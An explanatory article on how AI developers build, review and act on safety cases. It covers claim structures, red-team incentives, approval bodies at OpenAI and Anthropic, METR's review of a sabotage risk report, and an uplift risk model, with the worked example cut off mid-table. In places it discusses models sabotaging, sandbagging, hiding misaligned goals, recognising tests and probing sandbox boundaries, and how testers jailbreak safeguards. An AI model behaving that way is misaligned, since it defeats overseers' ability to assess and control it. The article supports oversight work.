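# How AI developers can use safety cases in release decisions, engineering choices and incident response

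## What a safety case is and which decisions it can inform

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough in a stated setting. Companies that run nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil installations must get a regulator to accept such a case before they build or operate. Since 2024, researchers and a few AI companies have been adapting the method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The developer defines "safe enough" for the system and argues that the system meets that standard, in a form that a sceptical colleague can check step by step.

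Developers build an AI assistant by training a model on a huge body of text and then *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples to change how it behaves. *Refusal training* is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline certain requests, such as one for a nerve-agent recipe. A *classifier* is a separate program, often a smaller model, that reads users' requests or the assistant's answers and flags or blocks the forbidden ones. Refusal training, classifiers and account bans are *safeguards*, measures that hinder harmful use or behaviour. A *jailbreak* is an input or method that gets a model to answer requests its safeguards should block, and a *universal jailbreak* works on nearly all such requests.

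### The parts of a case

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope.

The objectives state what counts as safe enough. They often set a ceiling on risk. In one illustration, risk becomes unacceptable at a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 0.1% ceiling over the whole period of deployment for a catastrophe of broadly similar size. If that period is a year, the second ceiling is ten thousand times higher than the first. Both figures are only illustrations, but the gap suggests how little the field has settled. An objective can also be a comparison, such as requiring a self-driving car to be at least as safe as a human driver, or a stand-in for risk, such as a level of ability that the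 model must not reach. Buhl and colleagues expect early AI cases to use stand-ins and broad wording because nobody can yet measure the risk directly.

The argument breaks the objective into claims. A *claim* is a statement, supported by evidence or further claims, that must be true for the conclusion to hold. Evidence can be a test result, a forecast, an expert's judgement or a record of how the company handles incidents. The *scope* is the system, users, safeguards and period for which the case is valid.

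Suppose a company wants to release a small model for six months as an assistant for anyone with an account. Its safeguards are refusal training, a classifier on every answer, and account bans. A safety case for that release could contain five claims.

| | Claim | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offering the assistant on these terms does not pose an unacceptable risk of severe harm through misuse. | Claims 2 to 5 |
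| 2 | Misuse could cause severe harm by two routes only: attacks on computer networks and biological weapons. | A study of possible harms, with outside experts |
| 3 | The model cannot give meaningful help with a severe network attack. | Tests on hacking tasks, including tests of a copy fine-tuned to do them |
| 4 | The model could help with a biological weapon, but the safeguards make that help so hard to get that the remaining risk is acceptable. | Results from testers who try to get past the safeguards |
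| 5 | Claims 3 and 4 will stay true for six months. | Forecasts of new techniques, monitoring, a plan for new jailbreaks |

Claim 1 is the objective. The first row also states the scope, since "on these terms" means these safeguards, these users and these six months. If claims 2 to 5 are true, claim 1 follows. Without claim 2, the company may have overlooked a third route to disaster, and the conclusion holds only for the day of the tests if claim 5 is removed.

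A reviewer can therefore check whether the lower claims together establish the top one, and whether the evidence supports each claim. The reviewers who do this are called the *case red team*, and they examine the written argument. They are separate from the *safeguard red team*, the testers whose work supports claim 4, who try to get past the assistant's safeguards so that the company can measure how strong they are. After the case passes review, it goes to a *decision-maker*, the person or body with authority to approve or refuse what the case argues for.

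### Unsafe until the argument succeeds

According to Buhl and colleagues, a safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe unless someone makes a convincing argument that it is safe. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to release it, which is the main difference between a safety case and a file of test results.

Suppose the company's classifier blocked 990 of 1,000 harmful requests in a test. Whether that is good enough depends on things the test did not measure, such as whether a determined attacker would phrase requests the way the testers did, whether the ten answers that got through could help anyone do serious damage, and whether a banned user can open another account and carry on. The company can leave these questions out of a report of test results, but it has to answer them in a safety case, because otherwise the test result gives no support to claim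 4.

In *Safety cases at AISI* (August 2024), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, points out that a red team's failure to break a safeguard is evidence of the safeguard's strength only when there is separate reason to think the team was capable and had a real incentive to succeed.

A company could truthfully tick off refusal training, a classifier and outside testing on a checklist and still release something dangerous, because a checklist covers the steps taken and not the risk that remains. In a safety case, the company has to argue that this risk is acceptable.

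The default does not protect against a gap that nobody notices. Clymer and colleagues take this objection from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who observed that safety arguments often omit important threats and that evaluators may not notice. Claim 2 in the small case is the obvious place for such an omission. A yes-or-no conclusion also doesn't show how confident anyone should be in it. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify confidence in an argument about cyber misuse. They found the numbers hard to produce, although trying to produce them could improve the case.

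### From oil rigs to language models

Developers in energy, petrochemicals and transport traditionally assured safety by following specific rules about a product's design. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules did not encourage developers to think through the safety of the whole system. Safety cases emerged as the alternative, and later spread to defence, aerospace and self-driving cars. The UK Ministry of Defence requires one for all the equipment it acquires. Under its Defence Standard 00-56, a safety case must provide a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

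Safety cases are widely used, but Buhl and colleagues report that there is little empirical evidence on whether they work, although most practitioners consider them effective. Some safety cases have been notorious disappointments. After a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed, Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", so that evaluators would concentrate on finding potential failures.

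AI also lacks some of the conditions that made safety cases workable in other fields. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that an aircraft control system is designed to a precise specification, produces the same outputs from the same inputs, and can be checked systematically for possible failures. Developers discover many of a large language model's abilities after training, and a new prompt or fine-tuning can change its behaviour. Safety engineers have also criticised how AI researchers have adopted safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) draws on established safety assurance to set out the limits of the researchers' current approach.

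AI developers began to refer to safety cases in 2024. By August, AISI could cite two examples. Anthropic had included "affirmative cases" in a sketch of its rules for more capable models, and Google DeepMind had listed a "safety case with red team validation" among its levels of protection. In January 2025, no frontier company had yet published a safety case, according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025). That June, the Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) reported that some developers and outside researchers were beginning to explore documentation inspired by safety cases. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still called a full safety case "an aspirational north star". Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the new processes the company had introduced. This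 is OpenAI's account of its own practice and does not show how rigorous the cases are.

### Three ways to argue that a model is safe

The simplest argument is that the model is unable to do serious harm, as in claim 3. Clymer and colleagues call this an *inability* argument. A red team lists the ways in which users, or the model itself, could cause a catastrophe if there were no safeguards. It then designs proxy tasks such that a model that fails them could not cause a catastrophe in any of these ways. The developer shows that the model fails even after fine-tuning on the proxy tasks, and argues that the fine-tuning would have brought out the ability if the model had it. The hard part is showing that the red team was about as inventive as users will be, since outsiders may find better prompts or build software around the model that makes it more capable. Buhl and colleagues expected the first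 AI safety cases to rely on inability, and expected the argument to stop working as models improved.

When a model does have the ability, the developer can argue that the safeguards suffice. Clymer and colleagues call this a *control* argument. It has the same structure, except that the red team now tries to defeat the safeguards, on the pessimistic assumption that some users or models will pursue the most harmful strategy open to them. Claim 4 is a control argument. The boundaries between categories are slightly blurred, because Clymer and colleagues count a model's own resistance to jailbreaks as a matter of trustworthiness. This makes little practical difference for misuse, because an attacker has to get past both the refusal training and the classifier, and it is natural to test them together.

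The remaining argument is that the model would not use its abilities to cause harm even if it could. These *trustworthiness* arguments matter most for models that act on their own for long stretches, and they are the hardest to support. A model may behave well in every test but badly in conditions the testers did not create, or on a rare input they never tried. It might also behave well during tests because it is waiting for a better opportunity. Clymer and colleagues predicted that developers would rely first on inability arguments, then on control, then on trustworthiness, and eventually on *deference*, where trusted AI advisers vouch for other systems. OpenAI's November 2026 account fits the middle of that sequence. The company wrote that it could not yet fully rely on its models' alignment (roughly, their disposition to behave as intended) to prevent harm, so during research it relied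 heavily on security and on sandboxes, which are sealed environments that limit what a model can reach.

### The case and the safety framework

A safety case concerns one system, whereas a *safety framework* is a developer's company-wide policy for assessing and limiting severe risks. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, looked for several elements in such policies, including thresholds of dangerous capability, security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), safeguards on its use, and conditions for halting deployment.

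OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm before the company deploys a model that reaches the "High" capability level. This requirement applies to every such model, and a safety case is one way to argue that a particular safeguard, such as a classifier, is sufficient for a particular model.

Buhl and colleagues want a safety case to show that the company followed its own safety policy and to explain why following it keeps risk acceptable, for instance why a model just below a capability threshold is safe to release. If that explanation is weak, the policy itself is flawed, which affects every other system it covers. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* therefore proposes that safety policies and safety cases inform each other.

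### Decisions inside the company

Buhl and colleagues describe three ways a developer can use a safety case. Senior managers can use it to inform major decisions, such as whether to start a training run or release a model. The development team can use it throughout the system's life to judge how safe the system is and which safeguards it still lacks. The company can also show it to customers, users and governments to earn their trust. Producing a safety case requires extra documentation, and better risk management wherever the company's existing work falls short.

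AISI's researchers pushed the method further into everyday work. Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, in *Safety Cases: A scalable approach to Frontier AI safety*, a paper that AISI announced in February 2025, present it as a way to demonstrate safety to decision-makers and to support the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the promises that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024. In the accompanying post, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, describe three situations:

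- A developer checks that an upcoming system meets the commitments in its safety framework, and may send the case to a third party for red-teaming.
- An engineering team consults the evolving case while deciding whether to fine-tune a model to refuse questions about stealing money from a bank.
- An incident response team, faced with a jailbreak on social media, goes back to the case from the system's release to decide whether the existing safeguards are still sufficient.

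Only release decisions resemble the formal approval that a nuclear regulator would recognise. Engineering choices and incident response depend more on the safety case's written structure than on a final verdict. In the small case above, a new jailbreak would cast doubt on claims 4 and 5 but not on claim 3, so the response team would know which evidence to re-examine first.

This matters because the same post concedes that nobody can yet write a "full and correct" safety case for a frontier system. Four months earlier, Buhl and colleagues had advised developers to start producing safety cases anyway, since practice would improve the method, but had warned decision-makers not to rely on them until the method was more robust. In their view, a developer should not deploy a sufficiently dangerous system if no one can make an adequate safety case for it.

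## How a case is written, attacked and approved

In the AISI post that lists these three situations, Buhl and colleagues also include a diagram of how a case should move through a company. The writer sends the case to a red team, which either rejects it and returns it with feedback or approves it and sends it to a decision-maker. The decision-maker can also reject the case and send the writer feedback. If the decision-maker approves it, the company acts on the decision.

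At the company that wants to offer its small assistant for six months, the writer submits the five claims with their evidence. The case red team does not object to claim 3, but it rejects the case because the testers behind claim 4 were employees who own shares in the company and would lose money if their tests delayed the release. The writer can now commission new tests from outsiders, ask for another safeguard, or narrow the scope to customers whose identity the company has checked. The red team must then review the whole revised argument, because a change made to support claim 4 can undermine another claim. For example, if the writer adds a second classifier, claim 5 now depends on someone maintaining it for six months.

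*Safety cases for frontier AI*, which Buhl and colleagues published four months before the AISI post, sketches a similar process with departments in place of single roles. A dedicated safety case team writes the case, an internal review team evaluates and approves it, and senior leaders make the decision. The 2024 paper recommends that different parts of the company write, review and stress-test the case, whereas the AISI diagram has one red team between the writer and the decision-maker. That team has to judge whether the case meets the company's standard and also look for ways it could be wrong. If it is short of time, it may neglect the second job. The 2024 paper suggests dividing the work using the Three Lines Model, a common scheme for allocating responsibility for risk. In its usual form, the people who build a product manage its risks, a separate risk function oversees them, and internal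 auditors check both.

The 2024 paper advises developers to commit to not deploying future generations of systems until a safety case has passed internal review. Without that commitment, company leaders could release a model even after the red team rejected its safety case.

Neither proposal settles the paperwork. A company could divide it up like this:

| Role | Receives | May ask for | Can block | Leaves on record |
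|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | Test results, expert studies, the safety framework, feedback from reviewers | New tests, changes to the safeguards or the scope | Nothing, apart from declining to submit the case | Every version of the case, with its evidence and assumptions |
| Case red team | The full case and the evidence behind it | Answers from the writer, access to the model, a repeat of selected tests | The case's passage to the decision-maker | Each objection, the writer's reply, and whether the reply settled it |
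| Decision-maker | The approved case and the red team's findings | Further tests, an outside opinion, stricter terms | The release, or whatever else the case argues for | The decision, the reasons, and any risk knowingly accepted |

The case red team is the hardest of these to staff. According to Buhl and colleagues, a good review body would understand both frontier AI and risk assessment, and have time to examine a case in depth. It would also have access to the model and the power to demand information. It should check some of the evidence itself, for instance by repeating a few of the capability tests. But the people best able to do this tend to be the least independent. The company's own safety team may have more time and more hands-on experience with frontier models than an ethics board, but it is closer to the people whose work it would be judging. Buhl and colleagues suggest starting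 gradually, with a provisional body that first advises on cases and later gains the power to decide.

### Testers with a reason to succeed

The safeguard red team is not part of this loop. The case red team has to judge how much weight to give the safeguard red team's evidence, which depends on how capable the testers were and how hard they tried to break the safeguards.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes what this requires of a hypothetical developer. The case covers novices, defined as people with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. Testers try to get the safeguarded assistant to answer a set of harmful requests designed by experts, and the developer records how long this takes. The developer claims that the testers are on average more competent than the novices, have comparable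 resources and are well motivated. If so, real novices will usually need longer than the testers did and the test will overstate the risk; otherwise, the test may understate it. The developer chooses who joins the team, and on what terms, to keep this claim true.

The developer hires contractors for their skill and credentials in getting past safeguards. It also runs a bug bounty, an open competition that pays outsiders for finding faults. The competition brings in a wider range of people, which matters because a small group with similar training might all overlook the same method.

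Contractors earn a flat wage plus a bonus that grows with the level of risk their results imply. Competitors in the bounty earn money only when they get requests answered, so testers in both pools earn less if they give up early. Contractors may still become bored, so the developer drops those who do much worse than their peers. This keeps the average skill high, but it could remove someone whose unusual approach rarely works but would have found a weakness the others missed.

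The contractors should not hold equity in the developer or stand to gain substantially from the release. Finding a serious flaw could delay the product and lower the value of any shares they held. Employees have a similar conflict, since they may not want to get in the way of their employer's plans. A half-hearted search makes the safeguards look stronger than they are, and overestimating them is more dangerous than underestimating them.

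The access rules are generous for the same reason. Testers may submit any input, rephrase a request, split it up, and piece together an answer from several conversations. They may start with the easiest requests, whereas a real attacker needs particular answers in a particular order. They can use anything a novice could get, including other AI models, social media, black markets and a cash budget. They also know at least as much about the safeguards as a novice would, so if the company plans to publish a description of the safeguards at launch, testers need it beforehand.

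The developer also tells the testers how good each answer is and lets them try again. A novice gets no such help, and might discover that an answer was wrong only when an experiment failed. Clymer and colleagues consider making the test more realistic by penalising wrong submissions heavily, or more pessimistic by giving the testers the correct answers in advance, so that they could see where the assistant had gone wrong. In the second case, the developer would have to stop the testers from putting the answer into the request and asking the assistant to repeat it.

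This design protects against an underestimate only for the kind of attacker the case describes. The testers' advantage over novices is no evidence of how they compare with a well-funded group that has its own experts. The design is also based on reasoning about incentives, not on a comparison of testers recruited this way with real attackers.

OpenAI now uses AI models in a similar role. In November 2026, it wrote that teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the live internet from its sandboxes, break through security boundaries and contact agents they should be isolated from. A model has no financial stake in the company, but the writer of a case still has to give some reason to think that the model was trying, because it might perform differently in a safety test than in real use. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists this problem, known as *sandbagging*, as an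 area for research.

### Who approves at OpenAI

OpenAI's closest equivalent to a case red team is the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of leaders from across the company. Under the April 2025 framework, it receives a Capabilities Report with the results of tests for dangerous abilities. It also receives a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, the remaining risk and any notable limitations. The Safeguards Report therefore contains most of the parts of a control argument.

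The group can ask for deeper research into a model's abilities or further tests of the safeguards, and it can consult outside experts. If it finds the safeguards inadequate, it can recommend stronger ones or different terms of release. But it cannot stop a release. It makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, meaning the CEO or someone the CEO designates, who makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Under the framework, leadership can also decide without the group's participation. Leadership appoints the members for one-year terms, which it can renew, and appoints the chair, who makes the group's final decisions.

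OpenAI's reviewers are in a weaker position than the red team in AISI's loop, because the decision-maker at OpenAI chooses them and can proceed without them. In AISI's loop, a case that fails review never reaches the decision-maker.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board acts as a check on leadership. The committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. OpenAI (2025) wrote in February 2025 that the committee also had the authority to delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. OpenAI has also promised the full board periodic briefings on safety and security.

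A board committee is unlikely to reverse a decision it knows little about, so these powers depend on the records that reach it. OpenAI promises to record the reports that go to the advisory group and the group's decision and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. They can also report suspected violations of the framework. For major releases, the company promises to publish its reasons for deploying the model.

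These arrangements were changing during 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by August the company was rewriting the framework, after its Astra model had come close to a critical threshold for cyber capability. Also in August, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

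In its November post, OpenAI confirmed that the advisory group and the committee, which now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, still have a role. Each stage of a model's development requires a safety review before the next begins, but OpenAI wrote only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. That wording is looser than in the 2025 framework, which gave the group a part in every release it covered.

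### What METR's review changed at Anthropic

Anthropic has published safety arguments about its models together with other people's criticism of those arguments. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) argued that the models the company had deployed by that summer posed a very low, but not fully negligible, risk of *sabotage*, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Two colleagues wrote an internal review, and METR wrote an independent one. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public.

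In its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic considered eight routes to catastrophe, including hidden weaknesses in computer code and sabotage of decisions inside governments. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a draft of its own internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR separately rated most of the report's claims on the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information, and how far METR agreed.

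METR found at least one significant flaw in the reasoning for seven of the 15 claims in its tables. It nevertheless agreed with ten of the claims and mostly agreed with four. It was uncertain about one, that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. One of METR's two main objections was that models can sometimes recognise that they are in a test, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how this affected its results. The other was that the evidence for the limits of the model's abilities was thin, since it came mainly from a small survey of Anthropic's staff.

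METR still accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible. The flaws METR calls "significant" create real uncertainty about a claim without overturning the conclusion. But METR (2026) said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. A red team that reviews a case before release does not have that evidence. METR's review also came too late to inform the original release decision.

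The review did change several smaller things. METR first found a significant gap in the information about whether Anthropic's training tasks rewarded power-seeking. Anthropic then shared more results from an automated scan of those tasks, and METR downgraded the issue to a minor one. Anthropic also disclosed that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the training environments, although people had done a basic check of those. Another of Anthropic's answers revealed flaws in an experiment on how well the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed. The model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected errors.

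METR also found a missing claim. Anthropic had listed the claims that would have to remain true for its conclusion to apply to similar future models. METR wanted to add that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale. If one did, weaker safeguards there might give the model more opportunity for sabotage, and Anthropic's argument about sabotage inside other AI companies would be much weaker. The case red team exists to find omissions like this, which a writer working inside one company could easily make.

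On 3 March 2026, three weeks after the first version, Anthropic sent METR a revised report, which METR expected the public version to follow. METR reached the same overall verdict on both. METR (2026) handled another Anthropic risk report similarly that May, publishing an original and an updated review, with an appendix on the differences so that readers could see how its assessment had developed.

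METR also reviewed the five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the Opus 4.6 report. It judged that publishing them would have done the company some harm and added little to the public's understanding, although it thought Anthropic could have released some of the information in one of them. Outsiders can't check that judgement, but they know that someone other than Anthropic has read the missing text.

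### Assessors inside OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside reviewers, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the newsletter writer thezvi. OpenAI describes the first assessments as "complementing our safety cases". Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining four claims, including that training did not encourage models to work covertly against their developers and that reasoning behind such behaviour would be detectable. This is close to the work of a case red team, since Apollo will look for reasons to doubt claims that OpenAI would like to rely on.

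How much Apollo can find depends on what it can see and whom it can talk to. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who found the terms much narrower. She said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx argued that employees help outsiders find blind spots, and that a rule like this could discourage those with something to report.

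OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

The publication terms are better for the assessors. Apollo will publish two reports and include in them the questions it was unable to assess. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learned from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

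### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod review

A writer whose job is to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, and reviewers who know that the company wants to release it may approve the case too easily. Leveson made this argument against safety cases in 2011. In her view, hazard analysis works because the analyst tries to show that a system is unsafe, whereas a safety case asks the writer to show that it is safe. Formally presuming that the system is unsafe until the argument succeeds does not remove this bias, because the writer chooses much of the evidence used to overcome that presumption.

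The standard example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, an aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that the people responsible for the case had largely assumed the Nimrod was safe, because the type had been flying for some thirty years, and had treated the case as paperwork. Buhl and colleagues cite Haddon-Cave and Leveson, among others, for what they call a core lesson from other industries, that errors and confirmation bias can seriously distort a safety case if there is no capable review body.

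Feakins, Habli and Morgan use the term "paper safety" for cases that merely confirm what a company has already decided. They think AI developers could end up writing such cases, because much of the research on AI safety cases focuses on deployment. In such a case, the developer finishes the model, tests it, finds no serious problem and concludes that it is safe to release. They contrast this with aircraft, which are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, with testing only one step. A writer who starts the case after training has missed most of the chances to change the model, and by then colleagues may be waiting for the release.

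Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, goes further and argues that writing safety cases has bad "epistemic effects", meaning that it harms how people reason about evidence. He thinks developers should concentrate on gathering evidence instead. Feakins, Habli and Morgan reply that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risks, starting when development begins. That answers Greenblatt only if companies write their cases that way, rather than putting them together in the last weeks before a release.

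### Remedies and the evidence for them

One proposed remedy is independent review. METR's exchange with Anthropic is some evidence that it helps, since METR found a missing claim, drew out flaws in an experiment and put its disagreements on record. But the exchange involved only one developer, which chose to cooperate, and the overall conclusion stood each time. Anthropic may have been right, or the reviewers may have lacked the evidence to show otherwise. The Ministry of Defence had an independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, but the adviser did not catch the faults.

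A reviewer could instead write the opposing argument in full. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a regulator might receive a safety case from the developer and one of Haddon-Cave's "risk cases" from a third party. Feakins, Habli and Morgan object that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, which were originally meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them. Neither group offers measurements comparing the two.

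A less ambitious version is to record counter-arguments one at a time. Safety engineers use the term *defeater* for a reason a claim could fail despite the evidence for it. For claim 4 in the small case, one defeater is that a banned user can open another account within minutes. The red team writes this down, the writer answers with a test of the identity checks, and the red team notes whether the answer is good enough. METR used a similar method in its review of the Opus 4.6 report, grading each disagreement and marking those that Anthropic's private answers reduced or resolved.

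Safety engineers keep a similar list of dangers, called a *hazard log*, which can be linked to a system that assigns the action needed on each unacceptable hazard. Such records make it harder for a reviewer to approve a case carelessly without leaving evidence, but they don't help with objections that nobody thought of.

The writer and reviewers can also say how confident they are. In the scheme that Buhl and colleagues propose, the developer explains its confidence in each claim as well as in the conclusion. Suppose the reviewers of the small case give each of claims 2 to 5 a 95% chance of being true. If the claims are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. If they are not, it could be anywhere from 80% to 95%. A decision-maker who sees four claims that each look nearly certain might not notice that the chance of at least one being false could be as high as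 one in five.

The weakness of this method is that numbers like the 95% are hard to produce. Barrett and colleagues had trouble producing them, and the AISI post lists the same difficulty among its open problems. METR used a few verbal grades instead, which are easier to assign but harder to combine. Unlike a plain approval, either method shows the decision-maker which claims the reviewers trust least.

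There is little measured evidence that this process leads to better decisions. Buhl and colleagues note that such evidence is hard to produce given the nature of risk. Catastrophes are rare, so a company that releases ten models without disaster has learned little about whether its review process was any good. The company could more easily test its reviewers by planting known faults in a case, such as a missing claim or a test with badly motivated testers, and counting how many the case red team finds.

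## How red-team results become an estimate of risk

Knowing that a skilled tester needs forty hours to get past an assistant's safeguards is not enough to decide whether the assistant is safe to release. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (May 2025) describes the missing part, a way to choose what to measure and to determine which value of that measurement corresponds to an acceptable risk. Three months earlier, AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* set out a general process in which the developer states what its safeguards must achieve, lists them, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are enough.

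In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer and colleagues work through this process with numbers for a hypothetical developer. The developer knows that its model could help someone cause large-scale harm, so it cannot argue that the model is incapable of this and has to show that its safeguards are sufficient. It measures *evasion time*, the extra time a user needs to get past the safeguards and have a given number of harmful requests answered. It then uses a calculation called the *uplift model* to convert evasion time into *uplift*, the expected harm with the assistant available minus the expected harm without it. The developer compares the uplift with its *risk limit*, L, the highest uplift it accepts.

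### From harmful requests to a curve

Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of the route to harm, in roughly the proportions a malicious user would ask them. The developer hides the set from the people who build the safeguards. Otherwise they could tune the safeguards to those particular requests, and the test would be a poor measure of how the safeguards handle others.

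Some requests may be too dangerous to show to testers. The developer can replace them with safer ones, but has to justify the substitution, for instance by showing that it trained the safeguards just as thoroughly on the substitutes. The choice of substitutes can greatly change the result. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a speaker reported that testers took about five hours to break one model on a narrow category of biological requests and about ten minutes on other harmful categories. Substitutes from a poorly protected category would therefore make the safeguards look about thirty times weaker than they are on the requests that matter. Overestimating the safeguards is more dangerous. If the experts overlook a stage of the route that the safeguards barely cover, the developer will assume the whole route is as well protected as its best-protected part.

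The safeguard red team then tries to get the requests answered. The developer scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the model would give without safeguards. For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the time spent evading safeguards, so a steep curve means weak safeguards.

### Bans and patches

Account bans are awkward to include in this test because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for weaknesses, and the results become erratic. In the main test, the developer does not ban anyone. It tells testers when they would have lost their accounts and adds the time they would have needed to replace them to their scores. To measure that time, it asks a separate red team to get past the identity checks and open new accounts. Experts adjust the result for illegal methods that testers cannot use. In a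 hypothetical case, if a tester spends 10 hours getting 20 requests answered, triggers three bans, and would need 8 hours to replace each account, the developer records 34 hours (10 + 3 × 8).

Red-team tests can understate how much patching reduces risk. The hypothetical developer adds newly discovered jailbreaks to its training data and updates the assistant and classifiers every 24 hours. A real novice who finds a universal jailbreak might be able to use only a few answers before the next update. A tester with the same jailbreak could work through the entire set of requests in an afternoon, which would make patching look useless. The developer therefore also patches the test system as soon as a tester has as many answers as a novice could use in a day, which is three in the paper's example.

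If testers rarely find jailbreaks, the main test provides little evidence about patching. To get more data from each jailbreak they do find, the developer can make several variations of it and give them to different testers to see how well the patches work.

Finally, the developer combines the testers' curves and extends them beyond the length of the test. This gives a distribution of evasion times for each number of requests, because some people will be faster than others. That spread can change the decision, as the worked example below shows.

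### The uplift model

The model compares three situations: no assistant, the assistant without safeguards, and the assistant with them. In each, the expected harm per year is

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, and D is the expected damage from a successful one, in deaths or money. The function f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend on an attempt, and p(t) is the chance that someone who spends time t will succeed. The integral multiplies the chance of success at each length of time by the share of people who spend that long and adds up the results.

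Only p(t) changes between the three situations. Experts on the threat estimate a, D, f(t) and p_none(t), the chance of success with no assistant. They use tests of the model's dangerous abilities to estimate p_pre(t), the chance of success with an assistant that has no safeguards. The red team's results enter through p_post(t), the chance of success with the safeguarded assistant:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

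In this formula, r is the number of requests answered, Q is the number of requests a novice makes per unit of time, and E(r) is the evasion time for r requests. Getting r requests answered takes r/Q without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) with them. The novice's chance of success after r answered requests is the same in both cases, but the delay means some people run out of patience before they have made much progress.

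The uplift is then

U = R_post − R_none

The formula for R_none should use p_none. The paper has p_pre instead, which contradicts its own definitions and would make the uplift of a safeguarded assistant negative.

### A worked example

The following figures for the company with the small assistant are invented, and were chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Each year, ten novices attempt to cause large-scale harm, so a = 10. Half of them give up after one month, 30% after three months and 20% after six. Without safeguards, their chance of success would rise with time as follows.

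| Months spent | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p_pre | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

Suppose the safeguards multiply the time needed for any given amount of progress by k. Then p_post(t) = p_pre(t/k). If k = 2, a novice who spends three months with the safeguards in place gets as far as one who spends a month and a half without them.

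| Time spent | Share of novices | p_none | p_pre | p_post at k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 6 months | 20% | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

With only three groups, the integral becomes a sum. The baseline risk is 10 × D × (0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.02), which is 0.07D. The other two columns are calculated the same way.

| Situation | Expected harm a year | Uplift |
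|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.07D | – |
| Assistant without safeguards | 0.40D | 0.33D |
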